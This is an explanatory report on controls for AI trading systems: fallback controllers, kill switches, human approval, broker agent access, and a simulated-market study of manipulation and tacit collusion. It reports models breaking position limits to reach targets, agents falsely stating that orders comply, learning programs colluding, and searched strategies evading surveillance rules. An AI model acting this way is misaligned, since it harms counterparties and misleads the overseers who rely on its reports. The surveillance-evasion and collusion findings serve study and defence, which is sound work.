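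ESMA describes several predefined responses to an alert. A firm might stop one algorithm in one instrument, market or client account, stop the algorithm everywhere, withdraw from a market, or use the kill function.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers of aircraft and other control systems use a design called Simplex to run a complex controller that they cannot fully verify. They pair that controller with a simple one that they can verify, and a small program chooses between them. Simplex is a form of runtime assurance.

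The decision program has to switch early enough for the simple controller to recover. In trading, the complex controller would be the learned strategy, and the simple one might be a program that only sells down positions. Before each order, the decision program would:

1. Calculate the position that the order would create, using the firm's own records.
2. Estimate the most that the fallback could lose while closing that position under a stated stress.
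3. Allow the order if that loss fits within the remaining loss budget. Otherwise, block it and hand control to the fallback.

Suppose the desk can afford to lose $5 million on one company's shares, and the stress test assumes the price falls 10% before the fallback can sell. After allowing for the cost of selling, the largest safe position is about $46 million. If the desk has already lost $3 million, the largest safe position drops to about $19 million. This rule is meant to leave enough of the loss budget to cover selling the position, whereas a $5 million loss limit would act only after the desk had lost the full amount. The decision program must also repeat the calculation as prices change, since a falling price can use up the budget without a new order.

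The order gate does part of this job, but it only rejects orders and does not manage the position left behind. A fallback can manage that position, but it adds more software that can fail. The fallback should not depend on the learned model or share its data feed, and the firm should test it regularly. An untested fallback is dangerous. When Knight removed its new code, it in effect fell back to a function that it had not retested since disabling the function's counter seven years earlier.

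The guarantee is also weaker in markets than in aircraft. Physics limits how far an aircraft can move in a fraction of a second, but a share can open 20% below the previous day's close. A $46 million position would then lose more than $9 million before the fallback could sell any of it. The design protects the firm only against the stresses the firm has chosen to allow for, and only if buyers are available.

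Once the fallback has taken over, the learned strategy should not resume automatically at the first good reading, because the two could then alternate, with one buying shares and the other selling them. A designated person should restart the learned strategy, as with the repeated-execution throttle.

### Doubts about kill switches

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record doubts about kill switches among members from banks, technology companies and universities. The views are the members' own, not the Bank's. At the February meeting, members discussed whether AI agents might make decisions too quickly for traditional escalation and kill switches to keep up. Some also asked whether a kill switch could disrupt critical functions, for example if shutting down a system also blocked payments across the financial system.

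The concern about speed is a good argument against relying on a person to press the switch, but a much weaker one against automatic limits, which can act on every order. The concern about payments is harder to answer, because a faster switch would only block the payments sooner. A firm can reduce the risk by separating its trading systems from its payment systems and giving each its own switch, but it needs to test the separation. Some members questioned whether AI posed new risks here compared with ordinary algorithmic trading. The Knight case supports them on speed, since its router acted faster than its supervisors could without using AI.

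A kill switch also doesn't help if nobody notices the fault. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record one member's suggestion in February that errors may become difficult to detect and that firms may have to monitor a system's individual components in real time, rather than its outputs. At the June meeting, one workshop distinguished failures that spread within minutes, such as an outage at a shared supplier, from related errors that build up slowly at many firms. The slow errors might become visible only when someone compares firms, so a firm watching its own positions and losses could miss them.

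Seers (2026) reported in June that the Bank was considering kill switches that could halt trading across a whole market. In September, Popowicz (2026) reported that the Bank's governor had called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation.

Another workshop at the June meeting proposed four steps for handling AI failures: identify the type of failure, detect it through observable signals, gather the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with predefined controls. This is a sensible way to plan, but waiting to diagnose a fast failure before containing it could be a mistake. Knight tried to diagnose its fault while still connected to the market, and lost an average of about $10 million a minute while SMARS kept trading.

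## What human approval can and cannot do

Automatic limits can stop a trade that is too large, but they cannot detect whether a trade of normal size makes sense. Firms often leave that judgement to people. A person can approve every order, approve only unusual ones, watch the system and stop it if necessary, or set its limits in advance.

| Form of oversight | What the person needs | Time to act | What can get past |
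|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each order | The order, current holdings, a live price and any news the model lacks | Seconds or minutes, before the forecast is out of date | Faults that also distort the screen, and faults after approval |
| Approve exceptions | The same, plus the reason software flagged the order | Several minutes, if there are few exceptions | Bad orders that look normal |
| Supervise and stop | Total positions, losses, alerts and a working kill function | Seconds after an alert | Trades made before the stop |
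| Set limits in advance | The loss the firm can bear, past order sizes and stress tests | Days or weeks | Bad orders within the limits |

### The time each order gets

A trader who spends 30 seconds on each proposal needs 3 hours and 20 minutes to review 400. If the system makes 4,000 proposals in a 6.5-hour session, one trader has less than six seconds for each, and reviewing them all at 30 seconds each would take six traders. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has doubted that a human can approve every action an AI agent takes.

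Waiting for approval costs money even when the trader has enough time to review every proposal. Suppose the desk's model makes all 400 proposals at the open. The last one waits 3 hours and 20 minutes, about half the session. If the share has risen steadily towards the forecast during that time, the expected gain has fallen from 0.2% to about 0.1%, and the 17,800-share order from the worked example now loses about $300 on average instead of earning $590.

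The desk can save time by requiring approval only for parent orders, since each one may be split into dozens of child orders. But approval then comes before the execution algorithm runs, so it can't catch a fault in that algorithm. In the unit error described earlier, the trader could have approved a correct $0.9 million order and the algorithm could still have submitted orders for $45 million of shares.

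A trader who reviews only exceptions can spend more time on each one. If software flags 1% of 4,000 proposals, the trader can spend five minutes on each of the 40 and finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes. On a turbulent day the software might flag 10%, which would take more than 33 hours to review. The firm should decide beforehand what happens to orders that nobody reaches, and the safest choice is to let them expire. Otherwise the trader will be tempted to clear the whole list at once, as Citigroup's trader did with the soft blocks.

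Even a trader with plenty of time can't tell much about a small forecast gain by looking at it, because daily price noise is much larger. The trader can contribute facts that the model lacks, such as a takeover bid announced a minute ago, and can notice when parts of the proposal conflict. For example, if a fault turns a buy order into a sale after the forecast is made, the screen shows a predicted rise next to a sale, and the trader can spot the conflict. But if the fault reverses the forecast itself, the screen shows a predicted fall next to a sale, so there is no conflict to spot.

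### Do people catch wrong advice?

Human approval is useful only if the trader can tell good proposals from bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A trader can avoid under-reliance by approving every proposal, or over-reliance by rejecting every one, without judging any of them.

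*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and a chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken its influence. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less. The experiment had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026).

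These results are discouraging for human approval as a safeguard because a warning about the adviser's motives did not help. But the chatbot was trying to persuade people, and an ordinary order ticket is not written to persuade. The results are most relevant to agents built on language models, which can write a fluent argument for each trade.

People often follow an AI's recommendation only in part. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each employee then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and could revise the choice. Of the 81% who revised, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and they made about half of the suggested change. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios.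 Neither recommendation was deliberately wrong, so the experiment does not show whether people catch mistakes.

Question-answering teams did much better in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where they gave a first answer and then saw answers from AI systems. AI misled them on only 1.7% of the occasions when their first answer was right, and they missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped. The 1.7% may make the teams look better than they were, because it appears to include occasions when the AI was also right and could not have misled anyone.

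The teams did worse when an AI seemed to confirm a mistake. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, they misled the teams more than 10% of the time. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed 64.5% of its chances to correct it. Showing traders a second model's opinion could therefore make them worse at catching errors the two models share. Skill at answering questions also did not predict skill at using AI. Some strong teams ignored good advice and some weak teams followed bad advice, so a firm should not assume its best traders will be its best approvers.

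None of these experiments tested professional traders approving orders. Traders know more about markets than pension savers do, and they may lose their bonus or job over a bad trade. But they make the same kind of decision hundreds of times a day, and nearly all the proposals they see are fine, which could make them less attentive than someone in a short experiment.

### Explanations and stated confidence

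The evidence is weak that showing a model's reasons on an approval screen helps people spot bad ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion with an explanation, and then chose again. When participants with no AI experience had been right and the AI was wrong, 73.3% switched to the wrong answer after seeing a text explanation. For participants with AI experience, bar charts were the most misleading format, with 59.0% switching to the wrong answer.

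Participants also rejected good advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, those with AI experience switched to the AI's choice 47.1% of the time, and those without it did so 51.0% of the time. The people in this study and the question-answering teams all made a first choice before seeing the AI's, so choosing first does not reliably prevent over-reliance.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports that earlier research was inconclusive but tended to find that explanations increased over-reliance. It cites a study in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its mistakes than people who could not, probably because they had too much information to take in.

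Other experiments found little effect either way. In Choi and colleagues' pension study, a short rationale made no detectable difference to how closely people followed the advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that participants liked explanations and looked at them, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted or how confident they were. A firm's traders may therefore say they find explanations useful whether or not the explanations help them catch more errors.

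A stated probability can also mislead when the model's choice does not follow from it. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) asked AI models to choose between a safe and a risky asset after showing them images unrelated to the payoffs. Pleasant images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the models' estimates of the probability that the risky asset was good. A trader who saw only the estimate would have had no reason to doubt the recommendation. The remedy is to have ordinary code calculate the order from the stated probability, or flag any order that does not match it.

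Going by Sanderink's results, uncertainty scores from conventional models could help a trader choose which orders to examine, but not decide when to stop approving orders.

### What approval is worth to the desk

A trader who approves orders can lose the desk money by rejecting good orders as well as by missing bad ones. Suppose a fault reverses 4 of the desk's 400 daily orders, and the trader mistakenly rejects 2% of the good ones. Each reversed order loses about $3,000 on average, because the price is expected to rise after the sale and the sale itself moves the price. The mistaken rejections block about eight trades a day worth $590 each, costing the desk about $4,700. The trader has to catch about 40% of the reversed orders to make up for this loss, excluding the trader's salary.

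Approval is more valuable against a fault that affects every order, because noticing one bad order can expose it. If a fault reverses every order and a trader has only a 10% chance of noticing each reversal, the chance of noticing at least one in the first 20 orders is 88%. Reviewing those orders takes ten minutes at 30 seconds each. Noticing an error helps in this way only if someone then pauses the system and investigates, rather than just rejecting the order. The calculation also assumes that the chance of noticing one error doesn't depend on whether the trader missed the others. If a broken price feed makes every order look normal, the trader can miss all 20 for the same reason.

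A firm can measure how often its traders catch faulty orders by adding orders with known errors to their queue. Software outside the approval screen must discard these orders even if a trader approves them. If traders catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%. At two planted errors a day, the test would take 50 trading days, but planting many more each day could make traders unusually alert and inflate the result. The firm should also count how many good orders traders reject. The approval rate alone is nearly useless, since a trader who approves everything is right 99% of the time if 1% of orders are faulty.

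On this evidence, human approval is a reasonable extra check on a few large or unusual trades. It should not replace the order gate for any check that code can calculate, and a firm should not assume that it works on thousands of routine orders.

### Who answers for an automated trade

Holding the approver responsible, though convenient, is unfair if they had six seconds to decide and a misleading screen, and it may leave nobody answerable for the model. FMSB instead proposes that every market-facing AI agent have a code owner and a business owner, who oversees the strategy's use and risk. It makes this proposal for a hypothetical case in which two dealers use reinforcement-learning agents to quote corporate bond prices, and says that highly automated systems without AI should have the same arrangement.

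In the desk's unit error, the code owner would answer for the fault and the tests that missed it, and the business owner for running the strategy without a cap on cumulative orders. If the code worked but the forecasts had gone stale, the main question would be why the business owner had kept trading. The two roles overlap while a fault is unexplained, so the firm should say in advance which owner must stop the system. Naming an owner does little to prevent a loss unless that person also has alerts, ways to intervene and enough information to oversee the system, which FMSB says accountable people need.

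FMSB also describes a sales trader who starts to rely on AI summaries of clients without applying judgement. It expects such staff to understand what the model is for and where it fails, and says that responsibility for a mistake cannot rest solely with the model.

FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, lists two risks that make it harder to assign responsibility. An agent may act beyond the authority its user gave or intended to give it, and its multi-step reasoning may make its decisions hard to trace. FINRA describes these as possibilities and reports no cases. Ling and colleagues found experimental evidence for the first risk: models broke a position limit when they could not otherwise reach their return target.

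*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert for FINRA, lists trade execution agents among six kinds of AI agent that brokers are beginning to explore. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to restrict what an agent can do, where to involve a person, and how to track the agent's actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording the model version used. These are suggestions, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply whatever technology a firm uses.

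If people approve the orders, the records should also include what was on their screens and how long they took, because an approval alone shows only that somebody clicked a button. The agent's own account of its reasons is a weak substitute, since agents sometimes write that an order complies with the rules when it doesn't.

### Customers' own agents at brokers

In 2026, retail brokers began letting customers use AI agents to trade. Many of these connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications use other companies' software. Robinhood (2026) opened its US platform to customers' agents in May, initially for shares only. Coinbase, a crypto exchange that also offers shares and futures, launched Coinbase for Agents in June. The German broker Scalable Capital followed on 25 August, as Sims reported in *German broker Scalable opens investment platform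 to major AI chatbots*. Interactive Brokers now offers similar connections.

| Broker | Who approves an order | Main limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, agents built into its app | The customer, unless they switch approval off | Money in a separate account |
| Robinhood, outside agents | The customer, unless they tell the agent not to ask | Money in a separate account |
| Coinbase | Depends on how the customer connects the agent | Optional caps per order and per 24 hours |
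| Scalable Capital | The customer, in Scalable's app | Read-only, restricted or full access |
| Interactive Brokers, standard mode | The customer, who submits each order | The agent can only prepare orders |
| Interactive Brokers, autonomous mode | Nobody | Cash in a separate partition, with no borrowing or short selling |

Where approval takes place matters as much as whether it is required. Scalable Capital's *Agentic Investing* says that customers approve orders in its own app before execution, so an agent that misreads an instruction cannot skip the step. For outside agents at Robinhood, approval depends more on the agent. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent told to act without asking can trade without confirmation. It also lists a tool that simulates an order and returns warnings to the agent, so the customer may never see them.

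On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app that, by default, need the customer's approval for each trade. It also plans a feature called Loops, which would let an agent trade repeatedly around the clock. A customer who wants a Loop to trade overnight will probably switch approval off to avoid waking up for each order. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that users can also limit how much the agent trades at a time.

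Robinhood says more than 150,000 customers have opened agentic accounts and that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account per day. Roberts describes these uses as transactions, but the tools also fetch prices and balances, so the number of trades is probably far smaller. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says an outside agent can read all of a customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in the separate agentic account.

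Coinbase enforces its spending caps on its own servers, where neither a prompt nor the agent can change them. The 24-hour cap applies to the total of all the agent's orders, much like the cumulative cap in the desk's order gate. Coinbase refuses any capped order it cannot value, which is safer than using a substitute price like the one that misled Citigroup's trader. The caps never block cancellations and do not apply to closing a position.

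The main weakness is that there are no default caps. Coinbase recommends giving the agent a separate portfolio, but these portfolios hold only crypto, and the agent can trade US futures only in the customer's default portfolio. A market order can also fill for more than the estimate Coinbase checked.

Whether a Coinbase customer is asked to confirm an agent's order depends on the model and how it is connected. In Coinbase's tests, Claude asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order in one turn. According to Coinbase's setup guide, the official ChatGPT plugin shows a confirmation card before each order, but a custom connection does not. Coinbase also warns that cheaper models may order the wrong product, such as ETH-USD instead of ETH-USDC. It advises customers to have the agent ask before ordering, though the customer would still have to notice the missing "C" to catch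 that error.

Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* requires customers to pass a 12-question quiz or approve at least ten of the AI's trades over two weeks before they can use autonomous trading. Ten trades are too few to establish that an agent is reliable, because an agent that makes a serious mistake on 5% of its orders has a 60% chance of making none in ten. Interactive Brokers also says that revoking an agent's access does not automatically cancel its pending orders, so a customer who wants to stop trading has to cancel those as well.

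All four companies make the customer responsible for the result. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says that Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents. In FMSB's terms, the customer is the business owner of the strategy, but its code belongs to an AI company that may have accepted no responsibility for the trades. A broker with access to a US exchange must still apply the SEC's pre-trade checks, but an order can pass them and be a terrible investment for the customer.

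On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins to clarify who is responsible, sending him 13 questions and requesting answers by 31 July. *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), an announcement from Foster's office, lists an eighth signer, Brittany Pettersen.

The letter asks whether using a third-party agent changes a broker's duties to its customer, what liability AI developers bear, and when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or investment adviser. It also asks whether the SEC has required or recommended order-size limits, approval procedures or transaction logs. The SEC does not appear to have published a reply. In late September, Roberts still described legal liability for agents' trades as unclear and reported Robinhood's view that hosting agents is not financial advice.

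## Manipulation, collusion and herding that size limits miss

The order gate and the approving trader both check one firm's orders, usually one at a time. Some orders pass every limit on price, size and position but do harm when combined with others.

| Harm | What happens | Why a size limit misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-trade | A firm's buy order trades against its own sell order | Both orders are a normal size, and the firm's position doesn't change |
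| Misleading displayed orders | A trader displays orders it means to cancel, so that demand or supply looks larger than it is | The orders rarely fill, and each can be small |
| Tacit collusion | Competing systems hold back from trading against each other, without any agreement | The orders are smaller than they would be under competition |
| Herding | Many firms sell the same shares at once | Each firm's gate counts only that firm's orders |

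A self-trade adds to reported volume without changing who owns the shares. It is often an accident, for instance when one of a firm's strategies buys a share that another is selling. Spoofing is displaying orders to mislead other traders, and its legality can depend on whether the trader intended to cancel them. Intent is hard to establish for a system trained only on profit, because it could learn that its displayed orders move prices without anyone having planned it.

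### Testing conduct in a simulated market

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built a simulated order book to test trading agents and the controls around them. The simulator covers one stock and tests one account. Software generates the rest of the market from random draws fixed in advance, so the researchers can replay the same market with and without a control and attribute any difference to the control. In some runs, but not others, the other traders' quotes rise when the book holds more buy orders than sell orders and fall when it holds fewer.

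The researchers score each control on three measures:

- **Detection** is the share of sessions in which surveillance software raises an alert.
- **Prevention** is how much a control reduces a strategy's gain from moving the price. The researchers find the gain by running the strategy with the price response on and off, and subtracting.
- **Cost** is the harm to legitimate trading, such as lost fills, worse prices and false alerts.

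A gate that rejected every order would score perfectly on prevention and never trigger an alert, so the evaluation also needs to measure the harm of blocking legitimate orders.

Two language models from Anthropic traded in 12-minute sessions, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 1,440 of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its open orders, its fills and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders. It had one of two tasks, neither of which called for manipulation. In half the sessions it had to buy 40 lots cheaply. In the other half it was a market maker, quoting prices to buy and to sell at the same time, with a cap of 30 lots on its position.

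Some sessions had no conduct gate. Others had a per-order gate, which rejected oversized orders, quotes at too many different prices, and orders that would trade against the account's other orders. Still others had an aggregate gate, which added a cap on the total quantity the account could display on each side of the book. Half the prompts included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

Neither model set off an alert while buying. In market making, every alert was a self-trade:

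| Model and prompt | Gate | Sessions with a self-trade | Average two-sided fills, in lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
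| Haiku, with reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

In matched sessions, the aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills (the smaller of the quantities bought and sold) by 3.2 lots, or about 15%, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 4.3 lots. Most of that reduction probably had little to do with self-trades, since only 16 of the gate's 89 rejections came from the self-trade check. Another 63 came from the limit on the number of prices and 9 from the cap on displayed quantity. A firm worried mainly about self-trades might therefore avoid much of the reduction by using the self-trade check alone, though the researchers did not try this with the language models.

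With the reminder, Sonnet traded with itself less and had no detectable loss of fills. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, which reduced its fills by 2.8 lots, about a fifth, for no detectable benefit. A firm should therefore retest such a reminder whenever it changes models. Sonnet still traded with itself in two ungated sessions with the reminder, so the reminder can't replace the check.

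The zeros in the table are weaker evidence of good behavior than they look, because a gate that rejects self-trades makes a self-trade alert impossible whatever the agent does. Nandi and colleagues prove a similar result for displayed orders. If the gate caps their total at twice the usual quantity and the alert requires three times, the alert can never go off. To judge the agent, a firm has to count the orders it attempted, including those the gate rejected. Sonnet's 16 rejected self-trades, for example, are better evidence of how it behaves than its lack of alerts.

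### When strategies pass the written rules

The researchers then searched automatically for strategies that gained from moving the price without setting off the written surveillance rules. Across 24 searches, the selected strategies passed those rules in all 2,400 test sessions. They also tried two other detectors on the same sessions. One compared the number of orders and cancellations with the number of fills, and the other was a small learned model.

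| Detector | Searched strategies caught | False alerts on a large market maker | False alerts on other legitimate traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Ratio of orders to fills | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Learned model | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Any of the three | 2,400 of 2,400 | 23 of 100 | 1 of 400 |

The learned detector's perfect score overstates its ability because it was trained and tested on the same family of strategies. It would also set off about 30 false alerts for a market maker that ran one such session in each of 200 shares. At that rate, the detector is more useful for choosing which sessions a person should examine than for blocking orders automatically.

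Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design evasive strategies. It refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. The refusals are encouraging, but they cover only one model and one prompt, and the search that beat the rules did not use a language model.

All of these figures depend on a simple simulated market, which has no rival traders who adapt and whose prices move more smoothly than real ones. When the researchers replayed some of the ungated strategies on real price paths, the written rules caught them in 16 to 23 of 30 periods. After a new search on real paths, that fell to three or four. The zero in the table understates how well the written rules work when prices are less smooth, but only until someone searches for strategies suited to those prices.

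The strength of the price response is also uncertain. The researchers estimated it from five Nasdaq shares on a single day in 2012, then checked it in ABIDES, a separate simulator with 1,116 artificial traders. Displayed orders moved the price there, but a display six times as large moved it no further. The same team wrote the strategies, the rules and the detectors. The language-model tests covered only one company's models, and about 7% to 8% of those sessions were incomplete because a reply was unreadable. These results do not measure how common manipulation is in real markets.

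### Collusion without communication

TradeGauntlet tests one account at a time, so it cannot show how several learning systems adapt to each other. Suppose two desks know that a share is worth 12 cents more than its price. Assume for simplicity that every 10,000 shares they buy raise the price by one cent and that both desks pay the final price.

| What the desks do | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
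|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 40,000 each | 8 cents | $1,600 each |
| Collude | 30,000 each | 6 cents | $1,800 each |
| One colludes, the other takes advantage | 30,000 and 45,000 | 7.5 cents | $1,350 and $2,025 |

When the two desks collude, both earn more by buying less. The people who sell to them get a worse price, and the market price reflects only half of what the desks know instead of two-thirds. A tighter size limit would not stop the collusion and might make it easier. Collusion can last if cheating today means lower profits later, even though either desk can gain $225 today by buying more.

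Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied whether learning programs would reach this outcome on their own. They started from a standard model in which informed traders trade alongside people who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sees only the combined orders. They replaced the informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, and repeated the game many times. Each program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each order size in each situation, usually picks the size with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they still earned more than competing traders would.

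Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways this can happen, one of which is a price trigger. In the example, a desk that expects a rise of 6 cents and sees 7.5 can infer that its rival bought too much and respond by buying 40,000 shares for the next two rounds. The rival then makes $400 less than it would have under continued collusion, which exceeds the $225 it gained by overbuying. The trigger works only if other people's trades do not move the price much, because otherwise the desk cannot tell cheating from noise. In the researchers' model, it also requires prices that reflect information poorly.

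The other way is a learning error that all the programs share. Profits from large orders vary more. If a program tries a large order and its profit is unusually low by chance, it lowers its estimate of what such orders earn and stops using them before further trades can correct the estimate. If the profit is unusually high, the program keeps using large orders and the estimate gets corrected. Over time the programs discard too many aggressive strategies and settle on cautious ones, which happen to be more profitable when everyone uses them. No program needs to monitor the others for cheating, so this can happen even in a noisy market.

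To measure collusion, the researchers compare the programs' profits with two benchmarks:

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (fully collusive profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means competition and 1 means full collusion. If each desk in the example earned $1,700, the value would be 0.5. The researchers also measured how strongly orders responded to information, how accurate prices were and how easily others could trade. Collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid.

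The most common objection is that Q-learning programs can need hundreds of thousands of training rounds to settle, against the same opponents in a market that stays the same. At one round per trading day, 100,000 rounds would take 400 years. At one round per second, they would take less than five days, but a live market could still change before the programs settled.

A firm could also train its program in a simulator. That answers the objection about time, but the program's rivals in the market won't be the ones it trained with. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) studied programs that set prices for goods, and found that collusion learned in training broke down when the programs faced new opponents. It survived better when the programs had fewer strategies to choose from. Training time is a weaker objection for language models, which are already trained.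 *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that such models reached prices above the competitive level in simulated markets within a few hundred rounds. These models also sold goods rather than trading shares.

The model's small, closed group of informed traders is unrealistic for shares in large companies. If a third desk joined the two colluding desks in the example, it could buy 30,000 shares and earn $900, and the original desks' profits would halve to $900 each. Collusion is more plausible where only a few firms trade, as in many corporate bonds. FMSB's hypothetical case of two dealers with reinforcement-learning agents is set in the corporate bond market. The simulations give such dealers good reason to test their agents together with unfamiliar opponents, but they do not establish that collusion is happening.

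### Many systems selling at once

Trading systems can herd without learning or sharing a plan. In the earlier example, a jump in correlations forced the desk to sell $141 million of its portfolio to get back within its value-at-risk limit. That is about $0.7 million in each of 200 stocks, well below the $2 million cap on its cumulative orders. Under the square-root formula, the sales push each price down by 0.12% and cost the desk about $170,000.

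Now suppose 50 desks have the same portfolio and the same limit. Together they sell $35 million of each share, and if the market responds to the total, prices fall by 0.84%. This costs each desk about $1.2 million, seven times what it would expect if it assumed it was selling alone. Each desk then has about $39 million left of its original $180 million. If the fall raises its volatility estimates by 10%, it has to cut the remainder by about 9% by selling another $3.5 million. Every order passes every check, and the desks sell because their risk limits are working.

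Simple rules already cause this kind of selling. A fund that promises twice the daily return of an index might have $100 million of investors' money and hold $200 million of shares. After a 5% fall, the fund is worth $90 million and its shares $190 million, so it must sell $10 million of shares to bring its holdings back to twice its value. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 26 November, cites recent trading in South Korea as evidence that such funds can amplify falls in share prices. The committee also judged that hedge funds reducing their borrowing had amplified a fall in AI-related shares after the US midterm elections. Spillovers to other markets were limited in both cases.

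Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in a speech on 30 June that AI agents could make this worse (*Agents of change*, Breeden 2026). She said agents might amplify volatility if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. Breeden therefore thinks regulators need to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

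In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, though herding was a potential one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). On 11 November 2026 Hall gave a speech that the Bank lists as *Principals and Agents*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

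Eight days later, the full committee concluded that agents could collectively destabilise markets even when each did what its owner intended, and that someone would need to assess whether system-wide safeguards were adequate. The committee still saw only limited use of agents in systemically important functions, but in March it had judged that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly.

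FMSB considers the risks of herding and collusion limited at present levels of autonomy. The Bank's view of current use is compatible with this, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be, because Breeden cites FMSB's own review for the claim that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. The two bodies differ more over how quickly that use could change. A system's level of autonomy is also a poor guide to the risk of herding. The South Korean funds followed a fixed formula, and 50 traders who each approved their own desk's sales could cause the same fall as 50 unattended programs.

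Little direct evidence exists on whether AI agents herd more than people or simpler programs. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank's tests would focus on herding. The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which puts agents built on language models into a simulated market, where Business Quarter says they act as portfolio managers. Breeden said the aim was to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding, but gave no results. Such a simulation could compare designs under identical conditions but, like TradeGauntlet, it would have difficulty reproducing how real prices respond.

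### How well the remedies would work

Surveillance of trading conduct is the best-developed remedy for self-trades and misleading orders. It works less well against collusion, because a cautious order is not suspicious in itself. To look for collusion, a firm could check whether its system trades less than the system's own forecasts and cost estimates justify. It could then replace the system's usual opponents in a simulator and see whether the system trades more. Regulators and exchanges can compare accounts at different firms, which no single firm can do, but they would still need to distinguish collusion from ordinary caution about market impact.

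Profit from moving the price is not a reliable sign of misconduct either. In one of TradeGauntlet's settings, a patient market maker following a legitimate strategy gained more from the price response than any of the searched strategies did.

Limits on displayed quantity can reduce the incentive to mislead. Nandi and colleagues found that a cap at twice the usual quantity at the best prices removed roughly 37% to 44% of the largest gains their searches found. These comparisons are rough because the researchers picked the best results after seeing the scores. When only orders near the best price affected other quotes, which the ABIDES test suggests is more realistic, the same cap removed between 0% and 24% of the gain.

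Halving the cap prevented more manipulation but seriously harmed legitimate trading. It shut out large market makers almost entirely, and a program slowly filling a large order completed 20 percentage points less of it. The looser cap had almost no effect on such programs and is probably worth having as one check among several, but a firm should not expect it to stop all manipulation.

Varied models might reduce herding if firms would otherwise buy forecasts or agents from the same few suppliers. Variety in forecasts would not have helped the 50 desks, because their risk limits caused the selling. If half of them used slower estimates of correlation and sold a week later, the first fall would be 0.59% instead of 0.84%. The fall shrinks by less than half because impact grows with the square root of the quantity sold. The slower desks would also carry too much risk for a week. No firm has much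 reason to accept that extra risk for the benefit of the others, and regulators would find it hard to judge whether two models are different.

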